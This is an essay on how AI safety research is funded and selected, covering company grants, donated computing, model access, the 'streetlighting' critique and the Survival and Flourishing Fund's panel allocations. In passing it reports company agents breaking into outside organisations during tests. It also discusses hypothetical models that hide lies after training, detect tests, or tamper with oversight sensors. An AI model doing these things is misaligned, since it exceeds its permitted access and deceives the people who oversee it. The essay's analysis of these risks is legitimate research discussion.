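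Direct company grants are small, however. OpenAI's contribution is worth $7.5M, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10M in 2023, but the fund now appears to be winding down.

Money that comes from company shares could matter far more. The OpenAI Foundation has more to give away when its stake in OpenAI rises in value. Its AI resilience programme covers protection against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people. OpenAI has called "AI resilience" essential, along with "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive models and learning from their use. Research on resilience is useful whoever funds it and whatever OpenAI does next, but it also fits a future in which OpenAI keeps releasing models. A funder with no stake in OpenAI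 might spend more of the same money on, for instance, ways to verify an international limit on training.

Gifts from Anthropic's staff could become larger still. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be tens of billions of dollars at 2026 valuations, though the pledges aren't legally binding. How closely such a gift ties the recipient to Anthropic depends partly on its form. Criticising Anthropic doesn't affect the value of cash a nonprofit has already received, but it could reduce the value of any shares the nonprofit was given, or of next year's gift from someone who still owns shares.

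### Computing power

Research on large models requires a lot of computing, which few universities can afford. AWS gives the Alignment Project's researchers free cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), and Anthropic has also contributed computing. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing that it values at $250M over five years, or $50M a year. One year of this is worth more than the Alignment Project's entire fund, which Business Today converts to $34M.

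Nvidia has reserved the computing for research on the safety and security of agents. Most of it will go to the wider British research community and some to three named groups. One of these, Oxford's BOLD laboratory, develops AI systems that learn, adapt and operate alongside people. Another, SOFAIR at University College London, explores new open-source AI designs. Such work may make AI more capable as well as safer. Nvidia will supply the computing through its British cloud partners, so the gift also brings users to businesses that run on its hardware.

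Computing worth $250M is less flexible than $250M in cash. A sociologist who studies how hospital staff come to defer to software needs an assistant and a travel budget, and she can't pay for either with processor time. A research group that studies AI agents can use the computing to run ten times as many experiments. If both do good work, the group will soon have far more results.

Mercor, a company that supplies human experts for training AI models, also offers a mix of cash and services. Its $5M safety fund covers researchers' hours, model use and time with experts on Mercor's own platform. Startups that sell AI training data can't apply, which rules out Mercor's competitors. The exclusion is understandable, but it shows how a commercial interest can shape a safety fund's eligibility rules.

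### Access to unreleased models

Access is harder for outsiders to replace than jobs or money. A philanthropist can replace a company's grant or pay for computing, but only OpenAI can let someone study an unreleased OpenAI model. Most researchers have no arrangement like those of the AI Security Institute, which has a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research, or METR, whose team at Anthropic can see much of what the company's own risk staff see.

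Outside researchers can still study open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. AISI found that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A model that is half a year behind is good enough for many questions, but not for finding out whether the newest model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Companies also use their models internally before release, which adds to the delay.

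Access also affects careers. A researcher who reports a surprising failure in a model that nobody else can examine is likely to attract more attention than one who reports a similar failure in last year's model. Her access then helps her get the next grant, even from funders with no connection to the company.

### Bias without corruption

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, explain how these advantages could bias a whole field even if every researcher in it is honest. A company only has to find researchers who already use methods that suit it and then help them do more research.

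Their main example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. These precede most heart attacks, so cardiologists in the 1970s hoped that drugs to suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed the idea but warned that the drugs might make some patients worse. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether people died, which is expensive and takes years to establish. Two other cardiologists, Morganroth and Winkle, judged drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which they could check within days or weeks.

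Drug companies preferred to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When the companies organised a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. They didn't fund the approach of Lown's group, though they didn't campaign against it either. When Winkle noticed possibly deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept to the quick method published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Eventually, cardiologists without company funding used the quick method too.

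A large randomised trial in 1989 found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. The drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (Lauer, 2018) compares the day cardiologists heard the first results to the day President Kennedy was assassinated. Morganroth had held the same views before the companies funded him, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. This suggests that the companies had selected honest people rather than corrupted them.

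Holman and Bruner then built a computer simulation to check that selection alone could do this. Twenty simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each scientist measures success in a slightly different way, so some methods make the worse treatment look better. The scientists share results and update their beliefs correctly. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer copies an existing scientist's method. A scientist who runs twice as many experiments is twice as likely to be copied.

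A simulated company then pays for extra experiments by any scientist whose method favours the worse treatment by more than a set amount. The payments never affect what a scientist believes, but they still make the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger payments make this worse. If all the scientists use the same method, the company has no reason to pick one over another, and the effect disappears.

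As an invented example, suppose that ten researchers use a method that gives results favourable to a company in 70% of studies, and another ten use a method that does so in 30%. Each researcher publishes one study a year, so half the results are favourable. The company then triples the output of the first group. A year later, twenty newcomers arrive and choose between the methods in proportion to the number of studies published with each, so fifteen choose the first method and five choose the second.

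| Situation | Studies using the first method | Studies using the second method | Favourable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Company triples the first group's output | 30 | 10 | 60% |
| Newcomers' own studies, funding continues | 45 | 5 | 66% |
| Newcomers' own studies, funding stops | 15 | 5 | 60% |

If the company withdraws its money just as the newcomers begin work, 60% of their results are still favourable, because they have already learned their methods. If the company continues its funding and another twenty newcomers copy the first twenty, the share of favourable results rises to about 69%, close to the limit of 70%.

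An independent funder can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added to their simulation a public agency that supported the most productive scientists, and it mostly funded the same people as the company. In the invented example, an agency might pay for 30 more studies and give them all to researchers who published at least three the year before. Those researchers are all in the first group, so the share of favourable results rises from 60% to 64%. If the agency ignores company-funded studies when it compares records, all twenty researchers are equal and it divides the 30 studies evenly. The share then falls to 56% instead.

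AI safety funders that rely on track records, as Coefficient Giving does, could magnify AI companies' choices about whom to hire even if they took no money from those companies. A researcher who spent two years at an AI company with excellent colleagues and plenty of computing power will usually have a better record than an equally talented one who spent them at a small university.

### What AI companies would select for

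The comparison with heart drugs is only partly apt, because a drug company wanted its product to look effective, while an AI company also needs to know when its product fails. An agent that deletes a customer's files loses the company business, so the company benefits from paying researchers to find such faults. AI companies therefore have less reason than the drug companies to prefer methods that find nothing wrong.

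AI companies have more reason to prefer research on faults they can fix. Suppose one researcher shows that a model lies to users in certain situations and that a week of extra training mostly stops it. Another argues that the same training teaches the model to hide its lies, and that no existing test could distinguish this from honesty. The company can act on the first result immediately. The second, if true, might mean that it should not release the model at all. The first researcher could get the larger computing budget even if no manager dislikes the second. Over several years, the field would learn more about correcting visible faults than about whether the corrections work.

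This is a prediction, not a finding. Holman and Bruner studied medicine and chose an episode that had gone badly wrong. In their simulation, newcomers copy productive researchers without asking whether the method is sound, but a good doctoral student might ask. A company may also prefer the better method, and its support would then help the field reach the truth sooner. Counting the topics of company papers can show what companies study, but not what their researchers would have studied elsewhere.

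In medicine, however, a trial that counted deaths eventually settled the question. Someone who doubts the usual methods for judging whether a powerful AI system is safe may have no equivalent trial to propose. If selection has favoured a poor method, the error could therefore last longer than it did in cardiology.

### The companies' case

OpenAI argues that the leading developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on advanced models and large-scale computing. This is often true. Their staff can study a model while it is still in training, read its reasoning and check whether a change to the training removes a fault. They also see many failures before anyone else. Without company researchers, the safety field would have to wait for each release and guess how the company made the model.

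Companies also publish bad news about their own systems. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that public scrutiny of AI safety grew after such disclosures. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep quiet. Even so, both companies disclosed facts that damaged their reputations, and neither could have done so without staff whose job was to investigate.

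These disclosures show that companies don't suppress every unwelcome finding. They are weaker evidence against Holman and Bruner's argument, which doesn't require any suppression. A company can report every failure its staff find and still influence the field by choosing which failures to look for.

OpenAI accepts part of this view. In explaining its grant to the Alignment Project, the company said that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans, and that some research should be useful even if today's dominant methods stop working. These are good reasons to fund outsiders, and also reasons for someone other than OpenAI to provide most of the money.

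### What the safeguards leave open

Coefficient Giving makes grants and also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in those companies. It gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, so that it won't profit when it funds AI policy work that affects the companies. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

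This removes the most obvious conflict. If a grantee's research leads to a strict law and the shares collapse, Coefficient Giving loses nothing directly. It would still have some reason to regret the collapse, because it also supports malaria prevention and may have to make up the charity's loss. The policy applies only "by default", which allows exceptions, and it covers only investments that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures make, not any shares that Tuna and Moskovitz hold personally. It also does not affect the other channels. A Coefficient grantee may still use donated computing, need OpenAI's permission to study a model, or hope to work at Anthropic.

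The Astralis Foundation has a stricter funding rule. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and none from governments or from political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its funding, so Astralis could lose a donor who disliked a grant and keep operating.

Astralis's rule covers only donors' employers. It doesn't cover shares that donors may own in AI companies, or investments that a partner organisation may have. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes an autumn 2026 call offering about $10M for research on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Astralis ran the call with Macroscopic, which takes no outside donations for its own grants but invests for profit in the areas it cares about. The rule wouldn't prevent those investments from influencing the call, though this doesn't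 mean that they did.

Astralis can also refuse company money more easily than many others can. It mostly supports governance and international cooperation, and a lawyer who studies treaties rarely needs a thousand processors or an unreleased model. A laboratory that studies deception in the newest systems needs both. Even if it turned down every company donation, it would still have to ask a company for access, and a company that disliked its last paper could refuse.

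Funders could reduce the pressure from jobs and computing without the companies' cooperation. They could offer salaries that last longer than a fellowship, buy computing for researchers who have none, and ask applicants what help they had with their earlier work. Ignoring company-supported papers, as the agency did in the better version of the simulation, would discard useful evidence of ability. A grant evaluator could instead compare applicants by what each achieved with the resources they had. But funders can buy access only from the developer.

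## The view that selection favours work that shows results quickly

Even a funder with no stake in any AI company has to decide whether to renew last year's grants. Finished work, such as a paper, a benchmark or a demonstration that a model misbehaves, is the easiest evidence to use. Some AI safety researchers think the preference for such work has drawn the field away from its most important problems.

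The best-known version of the argument is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he presents as a postmortem. Wentworth is the theorist whose recommended grant SFF withdrew in October 2026. He begins with the story of a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers do the same, which he calls "streetlighting".

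### How easier problems win

Wentworth imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a programme such as MATS. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to governance work. Bob has some toy results, so he keeps going and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob is no closer to solving any problem that humanity's survival is likely to depend on. But progress on those problems is very hard to measure, and anyone can see that Bob has produced something.

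Alice is sensible to stop, and a funder can hardly keep paying someone who has nothing to show. But if the same thing happens to hundreds of newcomers, most of the field ends up working on problems that yield quick results.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation through a third researcher, Carol, who realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, hiding the worst failures. She can't see where to begin, so she goes back to an easier version of the problem and justifies the choice afterwards. Two commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* disagreed about whether people really do this, with no evidence beyond personal experience. One doubted it because the field rewards anyone who points out a new difficulty. The other replied that five years earlier researchers had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard and they needed to eat.

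The postmortem contains little about how people like Bob go on to choose the next entrants, but MATS is an example of how they could. Its mentors choose the fellows, so a newcomer who wants to work on Alice's problem needs a mentor who still works on it. Courses may influence newcomers even earlier. A commenter complained that BlueDot's course had dropped its module on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason and choose. Someone who enters through that course may never learn that the subject exists. The field could then grow many times larger while adding few people to work on its hardest problems.

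### A higher bar for entry

Critics who describe AI safety as one closed community generally want to let in more kinds of people, but Wentworth wants stricter selection. He blames effective altruist student clubs for recruiting what he calls "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools", and thinks that progress on the central problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He doesn't insist on a doctorate, having only an undergraduate degree himself. He would also keep the new recruits mostly separate from the existing field, so that they learn from each other. His model for this is ILIAD, a conference for theoretical alignment research.

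MATS disputed Wentworth's facts in a reply. Only about 20% of its fellows in the previous four or so cohorts had been undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, the forum LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. These figures show that Wentworth misdescribed MATS's intake, but they don't settle whether the people it admits can make progress on the problems he cares about.

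MATS also selects more than one kind of researcher. In summer 2026 the offer rate in its theory track was only slightly lower than in its empirical track. If MATS were turning theorists away for being slow, the gap would probably be wider. But far more people applied to the empirical track, and the figures don't measure how many of those applicants had already given up on a theoretical question.

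Wentworth offers little evidence for favouring physicists beyond his impression of the people at ILIAD, and one commenter asked whether anything had come of that meeting half a year later. Another thought the work depends less on a physicist's skills than on creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before arriving at special relativity. A funder who screened for physics training could miss people with those traits.

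The people his pipeline recruits would also need somewhere to go. A physics doctoral student replied to the postmortem, saying they wanted to work on alignment but knew of no route except MATS and feared ending up in streetlight research there. Commenters then argued over whether a few months at MATS would be a useful education or permanently draw the student towards the usual topics.

### What theorists fund

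Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees with much of Wentworth's diagnosis. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he writes that nearly all AI safety funding goes to evaluations, control or interpretability, and that work on alignment itself is deeply neglected. As the fund's sole manager, he has had the chance to fund other kinds of work.

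Harms soon ran into the same difficulties as other funders. His *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* explains that an applicant's record is often better evidence than the application, but that relying on it creates a "streetlamp effect", which favours well-known people too much and makes the field insular. He is also wary of projects that a company like Anthropic would eagerly hire someone to do. Many applicants offered to test whether current models resist correction, which he considers easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work or a mathematical definition of corrigibility, two of the directions he most wanted.

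Harms's *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* describes the eight grants, which total $132,000 and range from $1,500 to $35,000. Most pay for benchmarks, training runs or other work with existing models. One gives two researchers $20,000 to spend eight weeks trying to formalise corrigibility. Ben Saudek, an undergraduate who had spent the summer writing conceptual essays that Harms admired, applied for money to train a model. Harms was surprised but gave him $3,000, partly in the hope that he would keep thinking about the theory.

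Wentworth would expect this pattern, but the fund's terms may have helped to produce it. Harms had suggested grants of $5,000 to $35,000 for work beginning in 2026, though results could come as late as 2027. He had also warned that he was unlikely to support theory too esoteric to interest people who make decisions about real systems. A theorist whose question would take three years to answer could reasonably have concluded that the fund was not meant for such work. Roughly half the fund goes to prizes for finished work, which spare Harms from guessing who will succeed but leave researchers to support themselves until they do.

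Iliad, the group behind the conference, recruits academics who are moving into alignment. Its *PIBBSS research residency 2026* calls researchers "with high academic standards" a crucial input to the field. It says residents will get help applying to Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute for another 6 to 24 months of funding. Iliad can choose different people from MATS, but those people will soon apply to many of the same funders, and even 24 months is short for some theoretical questions.

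### What experiments have taught the field

Another commenter on the postmortem gave the opposite account of its history, calling theoretical agent foundations "a castle in the clouds". The commenter thought that alignment research became grounded only when people began experimenting with real models. Some of the older theory had assumed an AI with unlimited computing power, or a clean boundary between the AI's reasoning and the world around it. Defenders answered that machine-learning theorists use similar idealisations, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to do without the clean boundary.

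Theorists had long warned that an AI might pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative, but it took experiments to show when and how often real models do this. Apollo Research, for example, could not have deduced from theory how often GPT-5.5 would suspect it was being tested.

People who work on real models don't necessarily think the hard part is over. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as fairly well aligned but maintains that the problem is still hard and unsolved. So a researcher can choose experiments while fully aware of the central problem.

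An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, predicted that alignment would advance as the rest of deep learning had, almost entirely through experiments and often through crude tricks. The history of engineering offers some support, since people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics. But anyone who looked through a bad telescope could tell it was bad, whereas an experiment on a model that can deceive its testers may appear to succeed when it has failed, a problem Carol could not overcome.

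The researcher Leo Gao, replying to Wentworth, drew a different lesson from AI's past. Many academics once dismissed larger neural networks as shallow imitation, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale, but that line of work turned out to be enormously important. Gao thought interpretability might be in a similar position. Wentworth largely agreed, saying that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. This is a big concession, because interpretability is one of the three areas that Harms says take nearly all the money. The critics' real complaint about interpretability may be that it is too slow, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that funders care only about quick results.

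Theorists also disagree about which problems are central. Paul Christiano published a list of 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker. A commenter on the postmortem inferred that most people must be wrong about where the difficulty lies, and guessed that stubborn work on irrelevant or doomed approaches had harmed the field as much as streetlighting had. A researcher can at least learn from a failed experiment to try something else. The separate community that Wentworth wants could make mistaken approaches harder to notice. A researcher MIRI once supported said that MIRI had been something of an echo chamber and had paid too little attention to earlier research.

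The same researcher suggested another reason why so few people work on theory. MIRI had pioneered the subject, and when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed. If so, the field might have moved towards experiments even with patient funders.

### Two applicants after one year

Suppose a funder supports two equally able researchers. The first wants to know whether models that cheat on coding tests also lie about it, and expects an answer in six months. The second wants to know under what conditions a model would stay honest as it becomes more capable, and expects to need three years. The funder reviews both after one year, which is a realistic interval. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its researchers won Alignment Project grants of $165,000 each for the first year's work.

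The experimenter has a paper and a plan for the next one. The theorist has found flaws in two definitions and can now state the question more clearly. She may be on her way to an important result or she may be stuck, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which.

Now suppose the funder has ten researchers of each kind and renews anyone with a visible result. In any year, 80% of the experimenters and 20% of the theorists have one. A theorist has to pass two reviews to get her three years. The last column shows what would happen if the funder instead asked theorists which approaches they had ruled out and why, and found 60% of the answers convincing.

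| Researchers still funded, on average | Experimenters | Theorists judged by visible results | Theorists judged by what they have ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After the first review | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| After the second review | 6.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Under the ordinary rule, equal numbers become a ratio of 16 to 1 against theory in two years, even if no one on the funder's staff dislikes theory. The funder loses little if the theorists with results after a year are also the most likely to succeed in the end. But if early results don't predict eventual success, it has stopped funding 96% of the theorists who would have succeeded.

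Researchers can anticipate such reviews. One commenter on the postmortem said they had recently given up the "paper grind" and would have done so sooner without short grants that required visible progress. MATS agreed in its reply that this was a problem and said it wanted some fellows to have one or two years to explore without the pressure of six-month grants.

Long grants that allow for failure, like those of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, would provide that time. But a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years has good reason to prefer the six-month experiment, if it helps with the problem at all.

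### What past grants could show

Many of Wentworth's critics agree that grants and jobs reward visible progress, and the replies include first-hand accounts of it. But he points out that, under his model, the easy problems could also be the right ones to work on. His conclusion that the field has gone wrong therefore depends on a further premise, that solving the easier problems does little to help with the hard ones. He assumes this in *The Field of AI Alignment* and refers doubters to other essays. In a later review appended to the post, one reader rejected the premise and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve.

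Grant records could test Wentworth's claim about selection. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, published reports on its grants. One of them, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), covers 18 grantees who received a total of $982,469. An investigator could take several years of these reports and sort the projects by how soon each was likely to produce a result, before looking at what became of them. She could then check which grantees won further funding and which changed subject. If Wentworth is right, people with slow projects should have lost their funding or changed subject more often than equally able people with quick ones.

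It is harder to establish whether that was a loss. Theorists and experimenters would both have to rate the funded work, preferably without knowing who did it, and they might not agree. One commenter proposed funding whatever forecasters expect MIRI to admire in five years, but this would satisfy only people who already trust MIRI's judgement. The records also cover only people who won grants, so they would not show theorists whom the fund rejected, or anyone who swapped a three-year question for a six-month one before applying.

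## Do different grant evaluators fund different work?

People who hold the four views of selection would have different people choose AI safety research, but they all assume, perhaps wrongly, that changing the evaluators would change the research. If any dozen competent evaluators would pick much the same projects, it hardly matters whether they are effective altruists, physicists or former AI company staff. If evaluators differ only by chance, replacing them would change which applicants get funded without favouring any kind of research.

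The best evidence from inside the field comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It has several evaluators consider the same applications, and for 2024 and 2025 it published how much each panel of evaluators gave to each project.

### How the S-Process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that its S-Process (short for "Simulation Process") generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. If a funder with twelve advisers let them vote instead, a project that everyone mildly likes would tend to beat one that a single adviser thinks is outstanding.

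Each evaluator first estimates how much good each further dollar would do for every applicant they assess, which is called a marginal utility function. The value usually falls as the grant grows, since the first $100,000 might keep a laboratory open while the tenth $100,000 might buy it a little more computing. Evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their numbers. The funder then estimates how valuable it would be to let each evaluator direct another dollar. Software uses both sets of numbers to simulate many ways of dividing the money. In 2025 the funder, Jaan Tallinn, could also adjust the final amounts.

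In a simplified, invented example, a funder has $300,000 to give away in blocks of $100,000. A laboratory that studies deceptive models and an institute that works on treaties both apply. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, score what each block would achieve.

| Evaluator | Laboratory, first block | Laboratory, second block | Institute, first block | Institute, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
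| Ben | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The funder trusts Ana a little more, and rates her first block at 10, Ben's first at 8, her second at 6 and his second at 5. The funder has three blocks to spend, so Ana directs the first, Ben the second and Ana the third. Ana gives her first block to the laboratory. Ben would have done the same, but the laboratory's first block is now funded, so he compares its second block, which he values at 3, with the institute's first, which he values at 6, and chooses the institute. Ana then gives the laboratory its second block. The laboratory ends up with $200,000 and the institute with $100,000. If Ben had directed the third block instead, he would have given it to the institute, reversing those totals.

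Ana and Ben both thought the laboratory's first $100,000 was the best use of the money, but they paid for different applicants, so anyone who saw only the payments would conclude that they had opposite tastes. An evaluator may give a project nothing because they disliked it, because they never looked at it, or because somebody else had already funded it.

### Three panels in 2025

In 2025 SFF had twelve evaluators in three panels, which it calls tracks. Six sat on the Main panel, three on the Freedom panel, whose theme is avoiding concentrations of authority, and three on the Fairness panel, whose theme is using AI to empower the disempowered. Applicants could flag a proposal for Freedom or Fairness, but all three panels could consider every application that qualified through an early "Speculation Grant". SFF also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that allocates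 money according to the average of all the evaluators' numbers.

The panels often disagreed sharply about how much to give. Among the recipients below, SecureDNA screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, and Palisade Research demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI models.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
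| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | $0 | $0 | $170,000 | $0 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |

The announcement lists 88 grants. Excluding the Synthetic Mean, 33 were funded by a single panel (19 by Freedom, 11 by Main and 3 by Fairness), 46 by two panels and 9 by all three. The single-panel grants were mostly small, and together they received about $5.2M from their panels, or 17% of the money the three panels directed.

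The two panels differed more over the size of grants. Main and Freedom each directed about $14M to $15M, and 46 projects received money from both. If we count only the smaller of the two contributions to each of those projects, the total is just $4.5M, so the panels allocated less than a third of their money in the same way.

The list omits projects that all three panels rejected, which makes the panels look less alike than they were. SFF's managers have said that the round had about 120 proposals. Freedom funded 46 of the 60 projects that Main funded (77%) and, on that figure, 25 of the roughly 60 that Main did not (42%), so the two panels agreed more often than chance would predict. Fairness funded 12 of Main's 60 (20%) and 9 of the others (15%). Main's choices therefore barely predicted Fairness's, although 21 grants are too few to be sure.

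Averaging the same evaluators' numbers produced yet another set of grants. Under the Synthetic Mean, 42% of the $3.58M went to just three organisations: FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. These groups presumably had wide support from evaluators who each preferred something else. The way a funder combines opinions can therefore change what it supports, even when the evaluators stay the same.

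### What the panel figures can't separate

MIRI's grant shows the most striking contrast in the table, but also one of the most misleading. Two of Main's six evaluators were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president, who presumably could not recommend money for their own organisation. Most of MIRI's award, $1.39M of $1.61M, was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute. SFF's algorithm boosted applicants who accepted money on those terms.

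The conflict of interest probably isn't the whole explanation. In the previous year's round, Main gave MIRI nothing and Freedom gave it $54,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Freedom's support then rose almost thirtyfold, though at least two of its three panelists, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, were the same in both years. MIRI's plans and needs may have changed, and Tallinn let the panel direct four times as much money in 2025 as in 2024, neither of which has much to do with who the evaluators were.

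The pattern was steadier for MATS, which received money from Main in both years ($639,000 and then $289,000) and none from the other two panels in either. Freedom's evaluators may have thought less of MATS than Main's did. But because the evaluators conferred throughout the round, Freedom's may instead have expected Main to support MATS and spent their own money elsewhere. The published amounts don't distinguish between these two explanations.

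Evaluators also didn't study every application. SFF's managers say they asked evaluators to skim all the proposals but required them to form opinions on only 50. If each evaluator in 2025 had picked 50 at random from about 120, around a fifth of the applications would have received no close assessment from a panel of three, compared with about 4% from a panel of six. In practice evaluators chose by interest, so a panel could have passed over an application it might have liked because the subject was unfashionable.

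Tallinn's deference also affected the results. Fairness directed $1.8M of the $34.33M total, or 5%, so it could not have funded 71 projects at the sizes Freedom did, even if it had wanted to. The three recipients that only Fairness chose, Wang's laboratory, the AI & Democracy Foundation and a collaboration with a Berkeley research centre, received 28% of its money. These choices suggest a different taste, but with a larger budget Fairness might also have funded projects that the other panels liked.

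Even the panels' themes are an unreliable guide to what they funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that evaluators crossed panel boundaries so often that the distinction between panels became less meaningful. Applications flagged only for fairness received $3.6M, twice the Fairness panel's entire budget, so at least half of that money came from outside that panel. Some of the differences also reflect preferences between causes rather than views about AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts 86% of the round's money in AI and 7% in biology. An evaluator who did not fund SecureDNA may have preferred AI to biosecurity.

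Evaluators rarely opposed grants in public. They could attach their disapproval to any grant on the list, and they did so for two of the 88. One went to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which at least two evaluators publicly disowned after it won $559,000 from Main. For most projects that one panel funded and another did not, no evaluator objected publicly.

### The same panels in 2026

The planned sizes of the panels have been the same since 2024, but their shares of the money have changed a great deal.

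| Panel | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $11.78M (62%) | $14.97M (44%) | $13.49M (21%) |
| Freedom | $3.29M (17%) | $13.99M (41%) | $31.22M (49%) |
| Fairness | $2.26M (12%) | $1.80M (5%) | $8.02M (13%) |
| Synthetic Mean | $1.69M (9%) | $3.58M (10%) | $10.40M (16%) |

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned $10M to $20M for Main and $2M to $4M for each of the others. The Freedom panel received about eight times the top of its range, according to figures collected by Manifund. The evaluators' own numbers can't account for a shift of this size, because the amount an evaluator controls depends on the funders. An applicant who appealed to three particular people on the Freedom panel had far better prospects in 2026 than in 2024, even if those people's opinions hadn't changed.

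The 2026 round also had two funders, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, while the 2024 and 2025 rounds had only Tallinn. The two used the same evaluators' assessments but made different choices. Of the 115 grants published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn contributed to all and Moskovitz to 70. Tallinn gave Oath Technologies $2.73M, and Moskovitz gave it $243,000. Tallinn gave Dovetail $19,000, and Moskovitz gave it $1M. METR received $775,000 and a matching pledge of $1.43M, all from Tallinn.

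These gaps might be disagreements, but Moskovitz also gives through Coefficient Giving and may see no reason to fund a group through SFF if he can support it another way. Tallinn could likewise hold back if he knows that Moskovitz would fund something. Two donors, like two panels, may therefore fund different work even when they agree.

### Grants that evaluators wanted and managers refused

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, can decline to handle a grant that an evaluator recommends. Manifund reports that SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September 2026 that the year's process had caused delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that SFC had not carried out some of the grants they recommended. SFC says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame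 public debate about AI.

To help with contested cases, SFC sent 30 to 35 proposed grants to the panel of nine outside organisations that it had formed that year. Each organisation could answer positively, negatively or not at all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that SFC at first mistakenly described the panel to evaluators as able to approve or veto grants, because of internal confusion for which Ashkie took responsibility. SFC usually tells evaluators how many organisations were for and against, but shares individual answers only with its staff and the funders.

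SFC invited organisations it had previously funded or worked with. Three of the four that have agreed to be named also won money in the 2026 round: the Center for AI Safety (roughly $0.5M), FAR.AI ($0.9M) and the Foundation for American Innovation ($1M), including matching pledges. This doesn't mean they judged anyone unfairly, and people who work on a subject are likely to understand its risks. But they were commenting on other groups in their own small field, and applicants had no way to learn what they had written.

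Oliver Habryka, who says he built the S-Process and later founded Lightcone Commons on the same model, has criticised this kind of intervention. On the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he called SFF's managers risk-averse and too opinionated about which grants to allow. By his account, one rule meant that even a joke about a fictional character advocating violence could bring a permanent ban, and he feared this would make people afraid to speak. Habryka runs a rival scheme, but his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, was also among SFF's largest grantees that year.

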